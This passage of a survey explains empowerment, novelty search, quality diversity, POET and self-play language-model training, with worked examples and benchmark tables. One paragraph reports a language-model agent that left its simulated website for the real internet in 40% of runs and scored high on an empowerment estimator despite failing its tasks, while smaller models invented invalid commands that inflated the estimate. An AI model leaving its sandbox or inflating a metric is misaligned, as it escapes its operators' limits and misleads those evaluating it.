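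The link with empowerment is partly built into the game. Crafter's achievements mark the meaningful changes a player can make, so a player with many achievements has necessarily exercised a lot of control. The researchers also computed empowerment from what each player had tried and summed it over situations, which favors players with broad experience. They trained agents on rewards for novelty, varied states and achievements, but none on empowerment. The agents with intrinsic rewards explored less well than the adults and, on most measures, less well than the agent rewarded for achievements.

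Other evidence comes closer to showing that people prefer empowerment. Lidayan and colleagues cite an experiment with Little Alchemy, a game about combining elements, in which people favoured actions that opened up more actions later. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more empowerment. None of this establishes that people explore in order to gain influence, though they may well like having it.

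### Measuring and training language models

Text creates a new problem for estimating empowerment, because a method that counts distinct observations treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different situations, even though they mean the same thing. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) convert each text into a list of numbers that is similar for similar meanings. They then train networks to pick out the real future from futures taken from other runs, with and without knowledge of the agent's action. The average difference between the scores with and without that knowledge estimates how much the action influenced the future. On small puzzles with a known answer, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values.

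Song and colleagues use the result to evaluate agents, which still receive ordinary goals in their prompts. In WebArena, a set of simulated websites, estimated empowerment followed task reward closely in three of four areas (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94) but showed no relationship in the shopping area, where the difficulty may have been reasoning about prices. Across the whole benchmark the correlation was 0.39. Estimated empowerment also rose when an agent that had to find a hidden username and password typed valid ones, though nobody had labelled that moment as important. Valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average and invalid ones −0.094. True empowerment cannot be negative, so the second figure is an artefact of the approximation.

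The estimator can also give high scores to models that perform badly. On the Reddit tasks, one model left the simulated site for the real internet in 40% of its runs. It failed the tasks but scored high because it could reach so many pages. In a customer-service test, smaller models invented invalid commands that produced a variety of error messages, and the estimator counted this variety as influence.

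Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply empowerment to the person using an assistant. They argue that a programmer typing predictable code has little influence on what comes next, so an assistant should write that code and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. Their method, Empower, cuts a human-written program at a random point and has a language model estimate how likely each of the next words is. The assistant trains on the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. If successive words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.68 and 0.21, so a threshold of 0.5 ends the suggestion after the third word.

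In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and it made 38% fewer of them. When a language model played the programmer, its success rate on coding problems was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with one that had received ordinary fine-tuning. The results are good evidence for stopping at uncertain points. They are weaker evidence for empowerment itself, because the algorithm measures how predictable the text is, which corresponds to empowerment only under further assumptions. The algorithm needs no ratings from users, but it learns from programs that people wrote and uses a threshold that the researchers chose.

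### What the designer still chooses

Klyubin and colleagues thought the measure's greatest strength was that nobody has to assign meaning to the agent's sensor states or actions. This is true of the formula, which they applied unchanged to boxes, mazes and signals. But someone still has to decide what the agent senses, and in the box experiment that decision determined whether the box mattered at all. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents this choice as a matrix that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. If *Lunar Lander*'s designer let the agent sense only its two leg contacts, the agent could never have more than 2 bits of empowerment, and it would probably stay close to the ground to keep them. The designer would then have specified much of the landing task without writing a reward for it.

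The horizon matters in a similar way. One-step empowerment in the maze depends only on the walls around a cell, while ten-step empowerment is higher in cells central to the whole maze. A designer also has to decide whether the agent commits to its actions in advance, as in the original definition, or can react along the way, as in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026). Evolving the sensor automates one of these choices, but Klyubin and colleagues still set the four-step horizon, the maximum number of sampling points and a small penalty for each point. They call the penalty's exact value arbitrary.

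Even with all of this settled, the formula gives an agent no reason to use the options it counts. It would keep an animal's eyes in a dark world if the animal could make and see a flash, even if the flash were useless. Song and colleagues point out that one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones. Klyubin and colleagues recommended that someone who doesn't yet know what to do should seek influence, which assumes that a purpose will turn up later. An animal's purposes come from needs such as food, but the agent on the grid has no such needs.

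An agent rewarded for empowerment may keep flipping a switch with many settings because it is easy to control, which Belikov calls "camping on a toy". An agent that can edit an image may fill it with random pixels, and two agents that can exchange messages may earn reward from meaningless ones as long as the replies are predictable. Belikov doubts that a better reward alone can solve this and proposes changing the environment. In his planned predator–prey environment, every action uses energy, and a tired agent moves weakly and erratically. Low energy therefore reduces empowerment, which gives the agent a reason to leave its toy and eat, although food earns no reward directly. Belikov reports no results from this environment.

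He also proposes combining objectives so that each covers another's weakness. For the image-editing agent, the reward would be

R = αR_empowerment + βR_structure + γR_diversity − λR_cost

The structure term is high when one part of an image helps to predict another, which excludes both blank images and random noise. An agent could satisfy it with the same checkerboard every time, so the diversity term rewards differences between images. The cost term discourages pointless edits. Someone must set the four weights, and Belikov acknowledges that barcodes or repeated textures might still score well. He does not expect the combination to be open-ended, because an agent could cycle indefinitely through a limited family of high-scoring images. He thinks open-endedness also requires a growing supply of challenges, for example from competing agents or newly generated environments.

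## Novelty search in a deceptive maze

Curiosity and empowerment reward a single agent for what it learns or could do. Novelty search applies a related idea to evolution, selecting for behaviour unlike past behaviour and ignoring the objective. The method first appeared in a 2008 conference paper. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gave the full account, with a robot in a maze as the main test.

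### Why aiming at the goal can fail

Deception occurs when steps that score better on an objective lead away from reaching it. In a woven finger trap, for example, pulling the fingers apart fails, and escape starts with pushing them together. An evolutionary algorithm has the same problem when its fitness function measures closeness to a goal, because selection discards steps that seem to move away from it. Researchers have long tried to protect variety in the population or break the task into graded stages. But the first approach still relies on fitness, and the second requires someone to know the right stages in advance.

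A simulated robot has a fixed time to drive through a maze from a start point to a goal. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, four more indicate the direction of the goal, and a neural network turns these readings into steering and speed. The objective-based search uses the fitness function f = b − d, where d is the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal and b is a constant that keeps f positive. Several dead ends run towards the goal, so a robot stuck in one can score higher than a robot that has started along the correct route but is still farther from the goal.

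### Scoring a robot by its distance from other robots

Novelty search needs a behaviour characterisation, the list of numbers that describes a behaviour so that two behaviours can be compared. Lehman and Stanley used two numbers, the coordinates of the place where the robot ended up. The search compares each new robot with the current population and with an archive of past robots that were unusual when they appeared. The novelty score is the average distance to the k nearest of these:

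ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k

Here x is the new robot's behaviour, μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour and dist is the squared straight-line distance between two end positions. The experiments used k = 15.

Suppose k = 3 and earlier robots ended at (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 6). The goal is at (2, 4), behind a wall. Robot A stops at (2, 1). Its three nearest neighbours are each at a squared distance of 1, so its novelty is 1. Robot B stops at (7, 5). Its three smallest squared distances are 5, 20 and 32, so its novelty is 57/3 = 19. With b = 10, the fitness function gives A 10 − 3 = 7 and B about 4.9. Objective-based selection therefore favours A, while novelty search favours B.

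The most novel robots reproduce with small mutations, and any robot whose score exceeds a threshold also joins the archive. With the maze experiment's starting threshold of 6, B would join and A would not. Once more robots have stopped near (7, 5), only robots that stop somewhere else score well. The goal plays no part in the scoring. The program checks whether each robot has finished within five units of the goal only to determine when to stop.

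Both versions of the search ran on NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. They therefore tend to find behaviours that a small network can produce before those that need a larger one.

### Results in the maze and on two legs

Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on a medium and a hard maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run, where one evaluation is one robot's attempt. As a control, they ran NEAT with random scores.

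| Selection by | Medium maze solved | Average evaluations, medium | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Random score | 21 of 40 | not reported | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than chance. When novelty search succeeded there, it needed 35,109 evaluations on average. It also produced smaller networks in the medium maze, where its successful networks had about 25 connections, compared with 67 for those selected for closeness to the goal.

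The maze's dead ends pointed at the goal, which might have favoured novelty search, so the second test was walking. A simulated pair of legs with no torso had 15 seconds to get as far as possible from its starting point, and its network sensed only whether each foot touched the ground. Most early networks fell over, and rewarding distance favoured the ones that fell farthest. Novelty search characterised behaviour by the position of the robot's centre of mass at every second, so falling in a new direction counted as new.

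Across 50 runs, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for objective-based search. The best novelty walker covered 13.7 metres, and the best objective-based walker covered 6.8. The novelty results varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04, so an individual run could turn out badly. Four in five novelty runs found a repeating gait, while over 40% of the objective-based runs settled on walkers that took fewer than four steps.

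*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reports a broader test on 360 mazes generated at random rather than designed to be deceptive, with ten runs of each method per maze. This time the methods evolved small programs made of instructions such as "turn left" and "if there is a wall ahead". Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than either objective-based or random selection. All three got worse as the shortest route to the goal grew, and few mazes with a route longer than 80 squares could be reliably solved by any of them. Lehman and Stanley concluded that novelty search also struggles to reach a specific distant goal from a random start.

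### Taking away the walls

Novelty search failed most clearly when Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the hard maze, so that a robot could drive out into a large empty area. It solved this version in 5 of 100 runs, and objective-based search solved it in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference. Outside the maze, a robot can reach a new place by driving off at a slightly different angle, which teaches it nothing about getting around walls. In the closed maze, once the robots had reached the easy end positions, reaching a new one required better navigation.

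The walls therefore served partly as an objective, by limiting where the robots could go. Lehman and Stanley argue that tasks often have such limits (a pair of legs, for example, can move in only so many ways), and that these keep novelty search from being an exhaustive search. They doubt that it suits problems without them, such as classifying patterns. Even in a closed maze, the search could continue forever by finding robots that stop at slightly different points. They concede that a human observer would find this underwhelming, which counts against their suggestion that open-endedness could simply mean continual novelty.

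### Who decides what counts as different

The main objection is that describing a robot by its end position already uses knowledge of the task, which is to reach a place. Lehman and Stanley reply to a related charge, that novelty is just another objective. They say an objective describes where the search should go, while novelty favours no particular region and changes as the search proceeds. This distinction holds for the novelty score but does not cover the choice of coordinates, which they agree biases the search.

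Their own variations show how much that choice matters. In the hard maze, they replaced the two coordinates with 200 positions along the robot's path (400 numbers) and lost no significant performance. They also laid grids over the maze and treated all robots ending in the same square as identical. Even a four by four grid worked, although it took about three times as many evaluations. But when they described each robot only by its fitness, the search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Fitness is the same for every robot at a given distance from the goal, so a robot in a dead end can count as behaving the same as one in a promising corridor on the far side of the goal. The search then does not reward the second robot for being somewhere new.

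Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, found that the effect of extra detail depends on the maze, so the result with 400 numbers may not hold in other mazes. They compared recording only a robot's final position with recording eight positions along its path, over 70 runs each. In the hard maze the two did equally well, probably because the earlier positions were strongly correlated with the last one and added little. The final position alone worked better in the medium maze but much worse in a star-shaped maze with many narrow corridors, contrary to their prediction. They speculate that robots got stuck in the corridors in many ways that looked nearly identical from the final position alone, so the whole path mattered.

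Their theory is that a good characterisation groups solutions whose mutated descendants have a similar chance of reaching any given level of fitness. They tested this on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, where a point had to move from one corner to the opposite one by small mutations. The grid is symmetrical about the diagonal joining those corners, so mirror-image cells have the same chances. Treating each pair as one behaviour cut the average number of evaluations from 63,440 to 27,427. Folding the grid along the other diagonal gives a behaviour space of the same size but treats the start and the target as the same place, and the search then found the target in only 6 of 70 runs. When the description included three more points that were irrelevant to the task, 29 of 70 runs failed to find the target within two million evaluations.

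Nobody can use this theory to design a characterisation for a real problem, because calculating the prospects requires knowing the fitness of every possible descendant. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good characterisation may be as hard as solving the problem, and that novelty search relies on prior knowledge much as other methods do. They also credit it with an advantage, since its designer needs to know only which features affect success, while the designer of a staged reward must also know how they affect it. In terms of the five points of human input, novelty search makes the formula in the measure general and moves the knowledge into the space where the formula is applied.

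Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2016), in *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, tried to take the choice of behaviour characterisation away from the designer. They recorded generic descriptions of robots' behaviour as the robots evolved on several training mazes, then used these records to learn a characterisation that would steer evolution towards success in similar mazes. The learned characterisation beat hand-made and generic ones, as well as objective-based search. The method needs less expertise about any one maze, but it needs a family of related tasks and a way to recognise success in them. It is therefore better suited to solving many similar problems than to searching without a defined problem.

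### Even coverage of a chosen space

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) help to explain why the characterisation matters so much. In *Novelty Search: a Theoretical Perspective*, they argue that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. This is useful because nobody can sample that space directly. An algorithm can pick neural networks at random, but most of them may make the robot do much the same thing, such as drive into the nearest wall.

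If the argument is right, the chance of finding a goal depends on how much of the behaviour space it occupies. Suppose successful end positions make up 1% of the reachable area. Uniform sampling would then need about 100 draws on average to hit one. Opening up the maze so that the reachable area is 100 times as large would raise this to about 10,000, even though the correct route is unchanged. This fits the failure in the maze without outer walls, though a finite run may not have settled into uniform sampling. Uniformity also depends on the choice of coordinates, since searching evenly over end positions is very different from searching evenly over distances to the goal.

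Novelty search does more than sample behaviours evenly. In the experiments in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020), the search kept producing individuals whose mutated offspring varied widely and evenly in behaviour, long after it had reached the edges of the behaviour space. A population with no new behaviours left to find may therefore still be good at producing varied offspring, which a set of random samples would not be.

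### About thirty choices by a person

If a search needs knowledge of the task, a person could supply it during the search instead of beforehand. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) tested this in the same two mazes. The idea came partly from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolve pictures by selecting the ones they like. Six people who already knew about novelty search each evolved five solutions per maze. They looked at a screen of robot behaviours, selected promising ones and pressed one of three buttons. The first produced mutated offspring, the second ran novelty search in the background until it had enough new behaviours to show, and the third ran objective-based search.

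| Method | Average evaluations, medium maze | Average evaluations, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Person with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Fitness with waypoints along the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Fitness by closeness to the goal | 55,066 | 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

Human guidance thus made the search three to four times more efficient and required about 30 choices per run. Even with a person making these choices, the search solved the hard maze in 402 seconds on average, 3.5 times faster than novelty search alone.

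Unlike the algorithm, the users could see the maze from above. The waypoint condition tested the effect of this advantage by rewarding robots for progress along the correct route. It did about as well as unaided novelty search, so knowing the route does not account for the whole gain. It also qualifies the original result by showing that although objective-based search fails badly in these mazes when its objective points through walls, a better objective recovers most of the lost performance if somebody knows the route.

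The users seem to have contributed judgements that are hard to put into a formula. They avoided robots that drove in unnecessary loops, and they searched repeatedly around corners where a robot had to learn to turn. They pressed the novelty button most often, for 48% of choices in the medium maze and 59% in the hard one, and used the objective for 22% and 12%. The experiment used only mazes, where people have good intuitions about what is promising. People might also recognise a useful leg swing in a walking robot's attempt that ends in a fall, but the experiment did not test that.

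### Pass marks and local winners

Minimal-criterion novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley proposed in 2010, addresses the problem of the missing walls. A candidate must meet a minimal criterion to stay in the search, but it gets no credit for exceeding it. Kistemaker and Whiteson describe the method as setting the novelty of any individual that fails the criterion to zero. In the maze without outer walls, a designer could require robots to finish inside the original boundary. Robot B's 19 points would then become 0 if (7, 5) lay outside that boundary.

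The analogy is with nature, where every lineage has to reproduce but can live in very different ways. Lehman and Stanley describe natural evolution as partly a passive search for novelty under such a constraint, though they say there is no evidence that it explicitly searches for novelty. In their version, a person writes the pass mark that filters candidates. This takes less knowledge than writing a fitness function, since the designer needs to know only what is unacceptable. A pass mark that is too strict would bring deception back by excluding a step that the search needs. POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, combines a pass mark with novelty.

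Quality-diversity search addresses a different weakness of novelty search, which does not reward improvements to a behaviour it has already found. A robot that reaches the goal clumsily is therefore not rewarded for doing it better. *Quality Diversity* (2016) defines the aim as dividing the behaviour space into niches and finding the best possible performer in each.

One such algorithm, novelty search with local competition, gives every individual a second score for the share of its nearest neighbours in behaviour that it outperforms. A slow walker with an unusual body can then survive, because it competes with walkers that have similar bodies. Another algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the behaviour space into a grid and keeps one individual in each cell. It picks an occupied cell at random, mutates a copy of its occupant, and assigns the offspring to a cell according to its behaviour. If that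 cell is already occupied, the algorithm keeps the fitter of the two. Researchers have used MAP-Elites to collect many ways of walking for one robot, so that it can change how it walks when it is damaged.

These algorithms restore an objective but apply it only among similar candidates. They also make it harder to choose a characterisation, because the variety people want often doesn't lead to success. In the mazes of *Quality Diversity*, one characterisation recorded the compass direction a robot mostly faced in each fifth of its run. Robots could show all 4⁵ = 1,024 possible behaviours without reaching the goal. Earlier work by the same group had found that such characterisations often delayed the first acceptable solution. The proposed remedy was to use two characterisations at once, with end position to find a way through the maze and direction to collect different driving styles. The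 designer then has to choose both characterisations and a quality score.

Novelty search is now most plainly in use as quality diversity. Stanley began building an open-endedness team in 2025 at Lila Sciences, a company that runs automated laboratories, and Lehman joined him. In *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), a profile of the team on the company's website, one member calls quality-diversity algorithms the field's "bread and butter". The company's projects include searches for mRNA medicines and for quantum dots, tiny crystals used in electronics. Another team member is writing software that records the ideas a language model has already suggested and asks for ones that diverge from them. This resembles an archive and a novelty score, with text in place of coordinates. The profile includes no measurements of how well any of this works. According to the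 profile, people will still set the priorities, allocate the resources and check that the results make sense.

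## POET, which invents its own obstacle courses

Novelty search looks for new behaviour in a fixed maze, so what it can find depends on what somebody put in the maze. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) lets the surroundings evolve too. The program, written at Uber AI Labs, generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and trains a separate walker for each course.

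Two years earlier, Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley had evolved mazes and maze-solving networks side by side. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. The mazes grew more complex, but the method did not reward a network for getting better at a maze it had already solved. It also discarded every maze that no current network could solve, including those that some network might have learned with a little training. POET keeps such courses and trains networks on them.

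### The walker and its courses

The walker comes from Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a game by Oleg Klimov, who also made *Lunar Lander*. It has a hull on two legs, with motors at the hips and knees. A neural network receives 24 numbers, ten of them distances to the ground and obstacles and the rest describing the body's own position and movement, and sets the four motors. At each time step the walker earns

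130 × distance forward − 5 × change in hull angle − 0.00035 × motor torque

or −100 if it falls. An attempt ends with a fall, at the far end of the course or after 2,000 steps. Wang and colleagues call a course solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points, which in their experience means that it walks reasonably efficiently.

A course is a short list of numbers, which mutation changes by fixed or random amounts.

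| Obstacle | Value when it first appears | Change per mutation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Gap width | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Step height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness of the ground | random, up to 0.6 | random, up to 0.6 | 10 |

The list holds a lowest and a highest value for each of stumps, gaps and step heights, and the program picks each obstacle's size at random between them. The program also stores the random seed so that it can rebuild the same course later.

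Each walker trains by evolution strategies, a method that estimates how to improve a network by trying out many slightly altered copies of it:

w ← w + α · (1/nσ) Σ Eᵢεᵢ

Here w is the network's weights, and n is the number of copies, 512. The program adds random noise σεᵢ to the weights of copy i and records its score on the course, Eᵢ. Noise that led to a high score counts for more in the sum, so the weights move in that direction by an amount that depends on α.

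### One new course, from mutation to training

POET starts with a flat course and a walker with random weights. In every iteration, each walker takes one training step on its own course. At set intervals, the program also creates new courses and tests walkers on each other's courses. The following example uses invented scores to show how POET handles a new course.

1. **Parent.** A course has gaps up to 1.6 wide and roughness 0.5, and its walker scores 240. A course may reproduce once its walker reaches 200, so this one qualifies.
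2. **Mutation.** The program makes 512 children from randomly chosen eligible parents. One child of this course has gaps up to 2.0 and roughness 0.9.
3. **Filter.** A copy of the parent's walker tries the child and scores 120. The minimal criterion is a score from 50 to 300, so the child stays in. A sibling on which the walker scores 20 is too hard, and one on which it scores 320 is too easy.
4. **Novelty.** The program measures the straight-line distance between the child's list of numbers and the lists of all current and past courses. The parent differs by 0.4 on two numbers, which is a distance of about 0.57. If the next four neighbours are at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.03, the novelty score is the average of the five, 0.8. The most novel children go first.
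5. **Transfer.** Walkers from all the other active courses try the child, both as they are and after one training step on it. One that learned on low stumps scores 170 and takes the place of the parent's walker. The program applies the minimal criterion again, because a course that looked hard may turn out to be easy for somebody else's walker.
6. **Admission.** The child joins the population. If that now exceeds its limit of 20 courses, the oldest one retires to the archive, where it still counts when the program measures novelty.

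Wang and colleagues describe the fourth step in two ways. Their pseudocode admits the most novel children first, up to a cap, while a passage in the main text admits those with the lowest scores. A score of 230 counts as a solution, but the ceiling for admission is 300, so a course can enter the population already solved if the walker scores no higher than 300.

### Direct training and hand-made curricula

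To test whether the invented courses were hard, Wang and colleagues took five that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each. They used the same evolution strategies, with five runs per course and up to 16,000 training steps. The best scores on the five courses were 17.9, 39.6, 13.6, 24.0 and 19.2, far below the 230 that counts as solving a course. The walkers had learned to move forward and stop at the first serious obstacle. One lowered a foot to the bottom of a wide gap and balanced there until time ran out. A walker loses 100 points if it falls, so most clumsy attempts to cross score worse than standing still, and the walkers never learn to cross. The reward is deceptive, as distance to the goal was in the maze.

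The team also tried a curriculum in which a walker began on flat ground and moved to a harder course each time it scored 200. At each move, every obstacle setting had an equal chance of staying the same or rising by one mutation step towards the target course. The targets came from three long runs of POET, and the team graded them by how many of three conditions they met: stumps of 2.4 or more, gaps of 6.0 or more and roughness of 4.5 or more. In Klimov's original game, these settings go no higher than 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0.

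| Level | Conditions met | Average POET iterations to solve | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging | 1 | 638 | often succeeds |
| Very challenging | 2 | 1,180 | fails |
| Extremely challenging | 3 | 2,178 | fails |

The comparison is biased in POET's favor, as Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge. All the targets are courses that POET had already solved, so its success rate on them is 100% by construction. They note that POET can't guarantee to reach a target named in advance. The budgets are also not quite equal. The curriculum received as many training steps as POET had spent on the course and its line of ancestors, but POET was training up to 20 walkers at once, in runs that took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The results are good evidence that a single path of rising difficulty is a poor way to reach these courses, but weaker evidence of how efficiently POET solves a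 problem that somebody actually has.

### Skills that move between courses

Unlike a single path of courses, POET transfers walkers between courses. In one run, the walker on the original flat course had learned to shuffle forward on its knees. At iteration 400 a copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until, over several hundred iterations, it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175 this upright walker transferred back to the flat course and replaced the kneeling one. After 3,000 iterations the upright gait scored 349. When the kneeling walker instead trained on flat ground for 3,000 iterations without any transfers, it stayed on its knees and scored only 309.

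In each of three runs, POET tried about 19,000 times to transfer a walker from one course to another, and the newcomer replaced the resident walker in 49% to 54% of those attempts. When Wang and colleagues turned transfers off for three more runs, POET solved no extremely challenging courses and covered significantly less of the space of possible courses.

Many of those replacements were probably mistakes, because scores vary from run to run and a single lucky score could replace a resident. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) required a newcomer to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both on arrival and after a training step. The share of tests that led to a replacement fell from about 50% to 22%, and the program created and solved equally hard and varied courses with about 80% of the computation the original used.

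### Enhanced POET

The original POET judged novelty by comparing lists of obstacle sizes. A designer who moved it from walking to another task would have to write a new list, just as a user of novelty search has to choose a behaviour characterisation. Wang and colleagues instead compare courses by how the walkers rank on them. The program runs every current and archived walker on each course. It clips very low and very high scores, because they indicate only that a walker fails or has nothing left to learn, and then converts the scores to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5.

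Suppose the fifth of five walkers keeps one leg raised. This wastes energy on flat ground, where the five walkers' ranks are (0.5, 0.25, 0, −0.25, −0.5). On a course with stumps the raised leg helps, and the ranks become (0.25, 0, −0.25, −0.5, 0.5). The straight-line distance between the two lists is about 1.12, so the course with stumps counts as new. If a rougher course lowers every walker's score by 30 points but leaves their order unchanged, its distance from the flat course is 0, however different it looks.

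With the old obstacles, this measure produced courses as varied and difficult as the hand-written one did, but used about 82% more computation. Unlike the hand-written one, it also works where nobody knows which features to list, so Wang and colleagues could replace the list of obstacles with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutation adds neurons and connections to this network, so courses start out flat or sloping and become more intricate.

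The team repeated its earlier tests on 15 of these courses, taken from early, middle and late in five runs. Direct training, with either evolution strategies or a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, solved none of the late courses. A smoother curriculum, which raised the ground from flat to its full height in steps of 2%, did not come close to POET on the late courses. Both direct training and the curriculum could solve early courses.

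To measure whether a run keeps inventing new courses, Wang and colleagues proposed ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it meets the minimal criterion against every walker the run has produced so far, including retired ones, and if the system eventually solves it. The first condition excludes courses that an old walker can already cross with ease, and the second excludes impossible ones. In runs of 60,000 iterations, the original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000. Enhanced POET's count kept rising almost in a straight line, though a little more slowly after 30,000 because harder courses take longer to solve.

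Most of the difference probably comes from the richer course generator, since the new novelty measure and transfer rule did not produce harder or more varied courses when the team tested them with the old obstacles. Wang and colleagues expect even the improved count to flatten eventually, once there is no new terrain left that this walker could physically cross. The walkers also did not develop one general skill. When the team tested the walkers from the first 80 courses of a run on all 80, none could solve most of them, and walkers trained on later courses often failed on earlier ones.

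### What people fixed

The task in every course is to move right without falling. POET generates the terrain, but the reward is extrinsic and its formula never changes. Of the five points of human input, a person still wrote the measure and most of the world. The walker's body is also fixed, which limits how wide a gap it can jump. Even the neural network generator gives each position a single height, so it cannot make a tunnel, an overhang or a moving platform. Wang and colleagues suggest evolving the body and the reward function as well, but did neither.

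The filter depends on the reward, because the numbers 50, 200 and 300 make sense only on its scale. If somebody doubled the 130 points per unit of distance, a walker that stops at the first obstacle could score above 50, and courses that teach it nothing would start to pass. Enhanced POET replaced the human-chosen list of features that make a course different with rankings of the walkers, but those rankings come from the same scores. Two courses that call for different styles of walking count as identical if the walkers rank in the same order on both. People also chose the 230 points at which ANNECS counts a course as solved.

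Regret-based environment design avoids fixed thresholds. In the version Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, one program builds environments for two agents. Its reward is the second agent's score minus the learner's, which estimates the learner's regret. If the second agent scores 240 on a course and the learner scores 60, the reward is 180. The reward is zero if both agents fail or both find the course easy. This reward therefore favors courses that are possible but that the learner has not yet mastered, and nobody has to decide which score counts as hard. People still design the reward and choose what the program can change.

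DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, varied the goals as well as the terrain. Its agents played in generated three-dimensional worlds, sometimes with other players, and each player had a goal, such as getting close to a particular object. A filter favoured tasks on which the agent beat a simple control policy but which it had not yet mastered. The goals were far more varied than POET's single instruction to walk right. But all of them combined relations that DeepMind had defined, and agents were rewarded for meeting the stated goal.

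### Language models that write their own problems

Programs and written questions offer a much larger space of tasks than ground heights do. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single language model both propose problems and solve them. Each problem starts from a short Python program p, an input i and the output o that the program returns. The solver has to work out one of the three from the others:

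- the output, given the program and the input;
- an input that would give the output, given the program;
- the program, given several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description.

The proposer receives some of its earlier problems and an instruction to write a different one. The system then runs the proposed program, rejects it if it crashes or uses certain risky packages, and runs it again to check that the result is the same. Python computes the answer, so nobody has to supply it. When the solver has to find an input, the system runs the program on the solver's answer and accepts any input that gives the right output.

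The solver tries each problem several times. If its success rate s is 0 or 1, the proposer's reward is 0; otherwise it is 1 − s. This gives the highest reward to problems that the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Other systems use 1 − 2|s − ½|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. With eight attempts, the two rewards compare as follows.

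| Correct attempts out of 8 | Absolute Zero's reward | Reward that peaks at one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised for code and compared it with models of the same size trained on human-curated problems. The scores are averages over three coding and six maths benchmarks.

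| Training | Curated problems | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The gain in maths is striking because the model practised only on code. The lead over the other methods is less certain. The models started from different variants of Qwen2.5, and those that trained on maths problems remained better at maths. On a Llama model, a method that used curated problems beat Absolute Zero by 20.5 to 19.2 overall.

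Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the reward for well-chosen problems matters less than the kinds of problem people had defined. With the general version of the model, the full system scored 46.8. The score was 45.4 when the researchers prompted the proposer instead of training it, and 43.3 when they kept only the task of predicting outputs.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested the system on two of the smaller models. When they replaced the proposer's reward with the one that peaks at one half, final accuracy dropped by 2%. They also gave each model multiple attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. The self-trained models did better with a few attempts and the original models did better with many, although the second difference was not statistically significant. The researchers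 conclude that this training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, and does not add new ones. POET's walkers started from random weights and had to learn every gait during the run, whereas a language model starts with what it learned from human text. "Zero data" refers only to what the model receives afterwards.

### Who checks the answers

Checking answers with Python is reliable, but it limits the system to problems whose answers a program can compute. *R-Zero* (2025) removes that limit by training two copies of a model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them, and treating the solver's most common answer as correct. The challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the solver's attempts that gave that answer. The method raised the scores of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by 6.49 points on maths benchmarks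 and 7.54 on general ones.

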